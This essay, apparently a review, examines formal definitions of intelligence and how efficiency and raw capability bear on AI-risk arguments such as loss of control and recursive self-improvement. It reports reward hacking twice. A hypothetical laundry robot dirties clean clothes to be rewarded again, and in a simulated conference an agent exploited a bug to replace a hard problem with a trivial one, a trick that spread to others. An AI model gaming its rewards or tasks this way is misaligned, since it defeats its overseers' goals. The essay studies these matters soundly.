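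Nobody could build the table, because it would be far too big for the observable universe. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) generously assumes that two people would exchange at most 10<sup>20</sup> bits before one decided that the other was conscious. A table of all such conversations would be finite, but its size grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Dividing a system's score by its storage would therefore give the table a score close to zero. But this measure would also rank Legg and Hutter's clever rat above an equally capable person with a bigger brain. If the tester counted only computing steps, the table might look very efficient, since looking up an answer can take fewer steps than working it out.

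Counting prior design works better. Yudkowsky's second version of efficiency includes the work somebody did to produce all the table's replies. Chollet's formula gives the table a score of about zero because the table starts with the whole solution and has nothing left to learn. Counting prior design also explains why the table seems unintelligent, since the thinking took place before the test.

*Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) makes a similar distinction. It applies Block's objection to Deep Blue, which relied on rules of thumb from human experts, but finds the objection much less plausible against AlphaGo, a Go program that taught itself. However, once AlphaGo stops learning, someone could in principle copy its choice in every position into a table that plays identically. The program and the table would differ only in their history and internal workings.

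A tester can't learn a system's size or history from its answers alone. Anyone who counts either one to rule out Block's lookup table therefore accepts his point that behaviour isn't enough to establish intelligence.

### Goals that somebody else supplies

In Legg and Hutter's measure, the environment supplies the reward, and in Chollet's, the tester decides which tasks matter. Yudkowsky uses the system's own preferences but doesn't judge them. A system can therefore score highly while pursuing something pointless. *On the universal definition of intelligence* gives the example of a laundry robot that is rewarded for washing dirty clothes, so it dirties the clean ones to wash them again.

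One reply is that these measures already cover most choices of goals. People usually choose a goal because it serves another one, as when a student takes a course to get a job. An agent that chooses such intermediate goals badly will collect less reward. The measures leave out only the choice of ultimate goals, and keeping that choice separate from intelligence lets a tester recognize great ability in someone with terrible aims.

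This reply works less well for a system that reconsiders its ultimate goals. Suppose an agent starts setting the panel of ten switches, then decides that its ranking of the settings was backwards. It leaves the panel in the setting it now likes best, the one it used to like least. That setting scores 10 bits by the new ranking and 0 by the old one. We can't use the formula to choose between the two rankings or to judge whether the change was wise.

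Scores of goal achievement are also an awkward fit for systems that only answer questions. A weather forecast keeps people dry only if they act on it. If a tester scored a forecaster by how dry its users stayed, the score would rise when more of them carried umbrellas, though it would be odd to say that the forecaster had become more intelligent. The tester could score the forecasts for correctness instead, but the goal of being correct may belong entirely to the tester.

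### Counting different answers

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, leaves out goals and rewards altogether. He defines a system's *intelligence density* as

log<sub>2</sub>(number of independent outputs) ÷ length of the system's full description in bits

Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help describe the other more briefly. The description includes the program and all its stored data. The table uses Choi's estimates for multiplication, in which each pair of numbers counts as one output.

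| System | Description in bits | Pairs of numbers covered | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small multiplication table | 700 | 100 | 0.009 |
| Large multiplication table | 70,000 | 10,000 | 0.0002 |
| Multiplication program, up to 2 digits | 800 | 10,000 | 0.017 |
| Same program, up to 100 digits | 800 | 10<sup>200</sup> | 0.83 |

(The paper gives 0.00005 for the large table, which doesn't match its own formula.)

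A bigger table has a lower density, while the program's density keeps rising as the numbers get longer. Choi says that a system *knows* a subject if its density grows without limit in this way. By this definition, an electronic circuit that adds numbers of a fixed length doesn't know addition, because longer numbers need a bigger circuit. Block's machine needs 10<sup>400</sup> stored replies to cover every 100-word conversation in a vocabulary of 10,000 words, so its density is about 10<sup>−400</sup>.

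The definition therefore answers Block without mentioning goals, but it doesn't require the outputs to be correct. If a system produces a growing variety of wrong answers, Choi considers it poorly calibrated rather than unintelligent. He also admits that a source of truly random numbers technically meets his criterion.

A simpler counterexample is a program that repeats whatever number it receives. If its description is 100 bits long, its density for 100-digit numbers is 3.3, four times that of the multiplication program. To rule it out, someone has to specify that the task is multiplication, which reintroduces an external goal. Without that goal, the formula measures how much variety a system can produce for its size. This is a reasonable way to tell a general rule from a list of stored answers, but it isn't enough to define intelligence.

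Choi sees his measure as complementary to Legg and Hutter's. His applies to a fixed rule in one subject, while theirs covers the ability to find or adapt a rule for each environment.

### One capacity or many

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes two positions that AI researchers often hold without stating them. *Realists* believe that intelligence is a single universal process that scientists can discover, and that systems can be ranked by how closely they approximate it. *Pluralists* believe there are many kinds of intelligence, each tied to a particular body and environment, with no common standard for ranking them.

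Oldenburg and colleagues count Υ as realist because its weights make sense only if all environments are *commensurable*, meaning that their results can be compared. Adding the results also lets success in one environment make up for failure in another. In the earlier example with three environments, a small gain in the simplest counted as much as perfect success in the most complex. A pluralist denies that there is any rate at which success in one environment offsets failure in another.

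The pluralists' main example is the desert ant, which finds its way home by tracking the distances and directions it has travelled. This works well on featureless ground but would be disastrous in a forest, where animals do better with landmarks. Realists reply that ants and people use different methods to solve the same problem, planning a path under uncertainty. Pluralists answer that "path planning" is a human label, and that an ant in a desert and a person in a forest face different problems.

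Legg and Hutter never claimed that one method is best everywhere, and even AIXI is best only on average, so the ant example doesn't refute their view. The pluralists' answer also seems too strong here, because a person with a compass would recognize what an animal does when it combines distances and directions to get home.

The octopus is a harder case because much of its nervous system is in its arms, which act partly on their own. A realist can say that the processing is spread out but still serves one agent. But a tester would have to decide whether the agent is the arm or the whole animal before calculating Υ.

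Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that pluralism has its own difficulty. If every successful way of coping with an environment counts as intelligence, every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that other properties, such as how dangerous a system is to other agents, would then be more useful.

Without comparing environments, there is also very little basis for ranking agents. Every agent is Pareto optimal across the set of all computable environments, so none can beat another in one environment without doing worse in some other.

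People can also use a weighted sum without believing that intelligence is a single real capacity. Statisticians combine the prices of bread, rent and haircuts into a cost-of-living index, weighted by what households spend, and they don't need to believe that these goods share an underlying property. An intelligence score can work the same way if its users agree on the weights, but it then describes performance on a chosen mixture of tasks rather than a universal capacity.

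### Four criteria for a definition

In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Joseph Chen compares definitions using four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. A scientific definition should be similar to ordinary use, exact, fruitful and, less importantly, simple. The similarity doesn't have to be perfect. For example, the everyday word "fish" once covered whales, but zoologists found a narrower concept more useful. Chen judges fruitfulness by how easily researchers can test a definition and how well the results reflect performance outside the test.

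Chen finds the definition of intelligence as reward maximization simple and useful for AI research but too far from the word's ordinary use. He argues that it favours greedy agents, whereas people admire a child who gives up one marshmallow now to get more later. But a measure of total reward favours the patient child. Chen adds that a good final result may be luck, though repeated tests can account for this. His stronger objection is that the same reward motivates subjects differently. A person may play a puzzle game for fun and a program only for points, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

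He groups Legg and Hutter's definition under *adaptation to an environment*, along with Wang's, which 56% of the experts in one survey endorsed. He rejects these definitions mainly because he finds them too broad. Some viruses infect several species, and tardigrades, which are microscopic animals, survive freezing and high pressure, but people don't usually call either intelligent.

This criticism treats intelligence as something a creature either has or lacks, although Chen himself says that numerical concepts are generally more fruitful than yes-or-no ones. A measure can give a tardigrade a very low score without implying that it is intelligent. Surviving frost also wouldn't help it much across Legg and Hutter's range of environments. Chen also objects that adaptation undervalues planning, but an agent that plans ahead collects more reward in many of those environments, including the one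 modelled on a slide.

Chen again objects that *learning efficiency*, the definition he associates with Chollet, is too unlike the ordinary use of "intelligence". By this definition, intelligence would seem to decline with age, because children learn some things better than adults. Machines would seem far more intelligent than people, because they can quickly memorize hundreds of thousands of items. He also says the definition assumes unlimited data and computing power.

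That misreads Chollet, who counts experience against a system because developers could otherwise raise its skill just by giving it unlimited data. Rapid memorization wouldn't earn a high score either, since it involves little generalization. The point about children is stronger, but it may only show that people ordinarily use "intelligent" to cover both the ability to learn and what a person already knows.

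Chen is right that learning curves can cross. Suppose Ann reaches 90% accuracy after 10 hours and 99% after 50, while Ben takes 20 hours to reach 90% and 30 to reach 99%. Ann learns more efficiently if the required level is 90%, but Ben does if it is 99%. Chollet's formula can determine who learns more efficiently only because the tester chooses the level.

Chen defines intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". In one of his examples, two people foresee a good olive harvest. One cuts back on olive oil until prices fall, while the other reserves olive presses and makes a fortune by renting them out. Chen considers the second person more intelligent.

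But reserving the presses also takes money, so the comparison has the same problem as Yudkowsky's village idiot with a bank account. Chen doesn't say how to weigh accuracy against benefit when one person predicts better and another profits more. He also concludes that his definition can't yet measure today's AI agents, because he thinks they lack some of the necessary abilities. That is a serious drawback for a definition meant to compare them with people.

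### What a better formula could fix

A change to the formula or the test would satisfy some of these critics. A tester can count prior design to deal with lookup tables, report results at several skill levels when learning curves cross, and check that subjects care about the reward. A system that only answers questions can have a separate score for accuracy.

A formula could include a term for how good a system's ultimate goals are, but somebody would first have to decide what makes a goal good. People who disagreed about that would disagree about the score, however well they understood the system's abilities.

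Block's objection is more fundamental if he is right that intelligence requires a certain kind of internal process. A tester would have to know which kind counts before adding a term for it, and task scores can't show that. Pluralists reject the overall sum whatever its weights, but they can still accept a formula for one kind of task, such as one that measures how accurately desert ants find their way home.

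## Using efficiency and raw capability in arguments about AI risk

People can argue about the danger of AI without settling what intelligence is. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, writes that if something is powerful enough to build a Dyson sphere, it hardly matters whether we call it intelligent. But it does matter whether an argument relies on efficiency or raw capability, and two common arguments about AI risk differ on this.

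One argument about AI risk concerns loss of control. If an AI system could outmanoeuvre everyone who tried to stop it, people might be unable to prevent it from pursuing goals that harm them. This argument depends on raw capability, meaning what the system could bring about with all the resources available to it. Another argument concerns self-improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good reasoned in 1965 that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design even better machines. He thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. This argument depends on efficiency, because growth speeds up only if each improvement yields enough further improvement for the resources it uses.

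Yudkowsky's definition, efficient cross-domain optimization, covers both capability and efficiency. But he says that he devised it for other purposes and that it may not suit the question of self-improvement. Historical records don't show how small a share of the possible outcomes a process reached, so he suggests reasoning about kinds of growth that people can observe more directly.

### A wasteful machine can still win

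Efficiency seems irrelevant to the danger from a single system. Deep Blue beat Kasparov even though it examined vastly more positions than he did. If a government spends a billion dollars on a cyberattack, the victims are no safer because a more efficient program could have done it for a million. Dividing capability by resources used would even hide the danger, since the one-switch device would again score higher than far more capable systems.

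Cost affects how many people can use a capability. Suppose an attack requires $10 million of AI use, and a criminal group can afford only $10,000, which is 1,000 times too little. If prices fall by a constant factor each year, the group will be able to afford the attack after log(1,000) ÷ log(yearly factor) years.

| Yearly fall in price | Years to close a 1,000-fold gap |
|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.0 |
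| 5-fold | 4.3 |
| 4-fold | 5.0 |
| 1.7-fold | 13 |

The first two rows use the range that Gundlach and colleagues found for the price of a given benchmark score, and the last uses Zhu's much slower index. The 4-fold figure comes from Genewein and colleagues, who cautiously estimate that better hardware and algorithms alone cut the computing cost of a fixed task by that factor each year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

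Anyone who could already afford the attack can run 1,000 copies of the AI for the same money. Each copy is no more capable than before, but Genewein and colleagues think a large, well-organized group of copies might achieve far more than one. Copies can share everything they have learned, and starting more of them takes much less time than training people.

Testing one copy may also teach us little about how a thousand will behave. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated conference at which AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some of the others tried to alert the organizers and eventually staged a boycott.

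Falling prices help defenders too, and Genewein and colleagues expect both attackers and defenders to use more AI as it gets cheaper. The newest systems may also use much more computation than older ones, so a defender who can afford them may be able to stop a thousand copies of last year's model. Falling prices therefore increase the danger most where defences improve slowly, or where an attacker has to succeed only once in many attempts.

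### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Whether self-improvement takes off depends on what Yudkowsky calls *returns on cognitive reinvestment*. An AI can use its thinking to get bigger or faster computers, or to find better algorithms. The return is how much additional thinking ability it gains by doing so.

Yudkowsky introduces the idea with a nuclear reactor, while warning that he isn't arguing by analogy. Each neutron in a reactor can split an atom and release more neutrons. The average number of new neutrons each one produces is called k. k can also stand for the number of further units of improvement that one unit leads to. If k is 0.5, an initial gain of 1 leads to 0.5, then 0.25 and so on, for a total of 2. If k is 0.9, the total is 10. If k is exactly 1, each round adds as much as the last, and if it is 1.1, the 50th round adds more than 100 times the initial gain.

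The length of a round matters as well. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes. The doubling was this slow only because a small share of the neutrons came out late. With the same k but no late neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that improves by rewriting its software or renting more servers can reinvest its gains quickly, while one that needs a new chip factory has to wait for somebody to build it.

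The argument for k well below 1 is that many problems need exponentially more computation for each equal step in performance. Yudkowsky models this by having an amount of work w produce a gain of log(w), which the AI adds to its next round of work. With w = 1,024 and logarithms to base 2, the gain is 10 in the first round and 10.014 in the second, and it hardly changes after that. In this scenario, somebody could build an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but a million copies would achieve only slightly more than one copy, and it might be cheaper to employ people.

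The case for k well above 1 rests partly on human evolution. Yudkowsky argues that evolution didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains don't seem to need exponentially more evolutionary work. People have also never been able to use their discoveries to make their brains bigger or faster, as an AI could. He therefore expects an AI's growth to be much faster than human growth has been.

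He admits that this version of the evolutionary argument is extremely simplified. Even if the timing is right, evolution and engineers search in different ways, and a step that was easy for one may be hard for the other.

### Hanson's slower, shared growth

Robin Hanson's position, as Yudkowsky describes it, falls between these two cases, though Yudkowsky notes that Hanson hadn't confirmed the description. The world economy already consists of intelligent agents who reinvest their gains, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades. That corresponds to a k slightly above 1, and replacing brains with computers is no reason to expect that to change. A single AI would also be tiny compared with an economy of more than seven billion people. Most progress in AI would therefore continue to come from the economy as a whole, and no single system would get far ahead of the rest.

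Slow growth in this sense could still be extremely fast by historical standards. Hanson modelled an economy in which computers can do skilled work by running copies of scanned human brains. He predicted that it would double in size every one to twelve months. People would have some chance to react, because growth would speed up gradually as AI became cheaper and did more of the work.

The growth rate also affects how much a lead is worth. If capabilities double every year, a developer who is two months ahead is about 12% more capable than its rivals. If they double every month, the same developer is four times as capable. Hanson's view that growth would be shared is therefore harder to defend near the fast end of his range, unless rivals can copy or buy access to one another's advances.

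Yudkowsky is right that the economic record can't show what happens when thinkers improve their own brains, because nobody has been able to do that. This makes the record less informative, but it doesn't show that the returns would be high. An AI might run out of easy improvements as quickly as a mature industry does. Yudkowsky treats the size of the returns as an open problem and asks for models precise enough that past observations could rule some of them out.

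### Is the feedback strong enough now?

Researchers can measure part of this today through *algorithmic efficiency*, which is how little computation it takes to train a model to a given level of performance. One measure is the time needed to train a model that predicts text as well as OpenAI's GPT-2. Better algorithms cut this time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 each year. Other estimates of the yearly improvement range from a factor of 1.5 for small models to a factor of 10 when researchers include every stage of training.

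Even a tenfold yearly gain wouldn't show that AI is driving its own progress, because developers have also been adding staff and chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, therefore ask whether progress would speed up if those inputs stopped growing. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*, and their condition for it is

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

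Each term is an *elasticity*, which gives the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. They estimate the terms as follows:

- *Return to research* is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both roughly triple each year, so the ratio is 1.
- *Effect of efficiency on capability* is about 6.5, with capability measured by Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks. A 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises a model's index score by about 0.065 points.
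- *Effect of capability on research* is how much more productive research becomes when the index rises by a point. Nobody has measured this properly, so they calculate how large it would have to be.

At about 15% per point, a 1% gain in efficiency makes research about 1% more productive, which is just enough to keep progress at its current rate without more people or chips. At any higher value, progress would speed up.

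For a rough comparison, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero, so each point raised productivity by about 9%. To reach 15% per point over the same period, the engineers would have had to become about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that self-sustaining acceleration isn't happening yet. They also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high and that speeding up engineers' tasks doesn't speed up research by as much.

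However, this conclusion depends heavily on the estimate of algorithmic efficiency. The next table repeats the calculation with other published estimates and the same assumption that research effort triples each year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Return to research | Threshold per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Initial training of the largest models | 0.83 | 18% |
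| 3-fold | Initial training | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of training | 1.14 | 13% |
| 6-fold | Recent models on many benchmarks | 1.63 | 9% |
| 10-fold | All stages of training | 2.10 | 7% |

With a sixfold gain, the threshold is about the same as the engineers' reported benefit, and with a tenfold gain, it is lower. Neither result would prove that acceleration has begun, because the engineers probably overestimated the benefit. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold now, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation is more useful for identifying what to measure than for deciding whether acceleration has begun.

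The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the latest points may be worth more than the earlier ones. When Anthropic compared its models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. The calculation leaves out the wider economic loop central to Hanson's view, in which better AI earns money that pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues expect that loop to be slower, but it would add to the total.

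On the other hand, AI researchers may run out of easy improvements. METR had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Each 1% speed-up by human contributors cost about $2,500. The agents found their early improvements cheaply but made almost no further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. The agents' results came from a single run, but they match what Cunningham and colleagues say many people have noticed informally.

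New algorithms may also help only when run on bigger computers. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which capability is the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training computation. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Doubling A alone changes nothing, while doubling both raises capability to 40,000. An AI improving its own algorithms on a fixed set of chips would soon stop becoming more capable. It might instead look for algorithms that suit small computers, which human researchers have had little reason to do while their supply of chips kept growing.

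Even a real acceleration might be narrow. An AI needs to be good at improving algorithms to keep improving itself, but it doesn't need to be good at persuasion, strategy or running a company. Algorithms are easy to test, so progress on them could be much faster than progress on tasks where success is harder to check. Loss of control presumably requires some of those other abilities. Anyone who argues that self-improvement would lead to loss of control therefore has to show that the gains would spread, as they might if a narrow system discovered a much better way to learn.

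### Does "intelligence" change its meaning?

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the standard argument for existential risk from AI relies on two different senses of "intelligence". Its first premise is that AI may become superintelligent, at which point people lose control of it. Its second is the *orthogonality thesis*, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. According to Müller and Cannon, the first premise requires *general* intelligence, the broad human kind that includes thinking about which goals are worth having, while the second requires only *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. The conclusion doesn't follow if "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, and they argue that if it has the same meaning in both, at least one premise is false.

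Müller and Cannon don't conclude that AI is safe. An instrumental system could still do great damage if people designed or used it badly, but Müller and Cannon don't attribute that risk to superintelligence.

One reply is that "general" can refer to the range of tasks a system can handle, whether or not the system questions its goals. Universal intelligence is general in this sense because it covers every computable environment, and it is purely instrumental because the reward sets the goal. The argument from loss of control requires only this kind of generality, since people could lose a conflict with a system that was better than they were at science, strategy and persuasion even if it never asked whether its goal was worthwhile.

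Yudkowsky defends the orthogonality thesis by describing how to build an example. Suppose a system can accurately predict how many paperclips would result from any action. Connecting it to machinery that carries out whichever action leads to the most paperclips would create a capable agent whose only goal is to make paperclips. The agent could think about its goal and understand why people find it pointless. But it would still keep the goal, because changing it would lead to fewer paperclips.

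Müller and Cannon could answer that this describes an agent whose reflection can never change anything, which isn't what people mean by thinking about one's goals. People do sometimes give up an aim because they come to see it as worthless. That is a reasonable point about human intelligence, but it supports their argument only if a system needs that kind of intelligence to become dangerously capable, and the measures in this field give no reason to think it does.

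According to the orthogonality thesis, such agents are possible, but the thesis doesn't show that developers are likely to build one. An argument for risk therefore also needs evidence about the goals that real training methods produce.

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein and colleagues, also mixes capability with efficiency. It uses "AGI" for a system about as intelligent as a typical person and "ASI" for one far above that level at almost everything. It defines AI progress as including both effectiveness, meaning success at tasks no system could do before, and efficiency, meaning the same results from fewer resources. It then formalizes progress as a rise in the Legg–Hutter score. But that score ignores computation, so it stays the same when a system gives exactly the same answers with a tenth of the computation.

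Efficiency can still raise capability indirectly, if the developer uses the savings to let the system think for longer or to run more copies. Genewein and colleagues allow for this by counting millions of cooperating copies as a single ASI. They say that an ASI should at least outperform tens of thousands of experts working together on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and should take perhaps a tenth of the time. Enough copies of an ordinary, inefficient system could in principle meet that standard. The term "ASI" therefore describes what the copies can do together, and leaves open how efficient each one is. The argument from loss of control depends only on this combined capability.

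### What complexity theory can rule out

Some critics think mathematics limits how far AI can improve itself. Computer scientists classify problems by how quickly the work grows as the problem gets larger, and for many important problems, no known method avoids explosive growth in the worst case. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* examines one such argument, by the writer Ramez Naam. Naam says that if the difficulty of designing an intelligence grows with the square of its level, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

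The figure of 70% seems wrong on Naam's own assumptions. Suppose the team has an intelligence of 1 and its work was enough to build an AI with an intelligence of 2. That AI does twice as much work in the same time, which is enough to build a successor with an intelligence of about 2.8, because 2.8 squared is about twice 2 squared. The next generations reach about 3.4 and 3.7, approaching 4. Naam's broader claim still holds, since growth does slow. But intelligence approaches a ceiling only because each generation gets the same amount of time and starts from scratch. If each AI can add to its predecessors' work, intelligence keeps rising by the same amount each year, without exploding or levelling off.

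*Complexity no Bar to AI* also questions whether the explosive growth applies to problems that matter in practice. Trying every route is impractical even for 30 cities, but better programs have found the exact shortest tour through 85,900. A tour of 1,904,711 cities found by 2007 was within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. An agent can also change the problem, as when a warehouse owner puts barcodes on the floor so that a robot with poor vision can work well. Theorems about worst cases don't rule out these approaches.

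Genewein and colleagues agree that such limits may be "quite vacuous" as predictions. No machine will ever play provably perfect chess, yet programs play it far better than any person. A proof that some useful task has no good approximate solution either would help, but theorists know much less about that. For many tasks, the only way to find out how good an approximation can be with little compute may be to look for one and run it.

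Rising difficulty still limits how much efficiency can improve performance. If every further step in performance doubles the computation required, a 1,000-fold gain in efficiency adds only about ten steps. This limit could be enough to stop an intelligence explosion, because each round of self-improvement would need twice as much computation as the one before. It is much less reassuring about loss of control. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that robots could defeat humanity without solving the hardest problems efficiently, as long as their imperfect rules of thumb worked better than ours. Ten steps might be more than enough to give them such rules.
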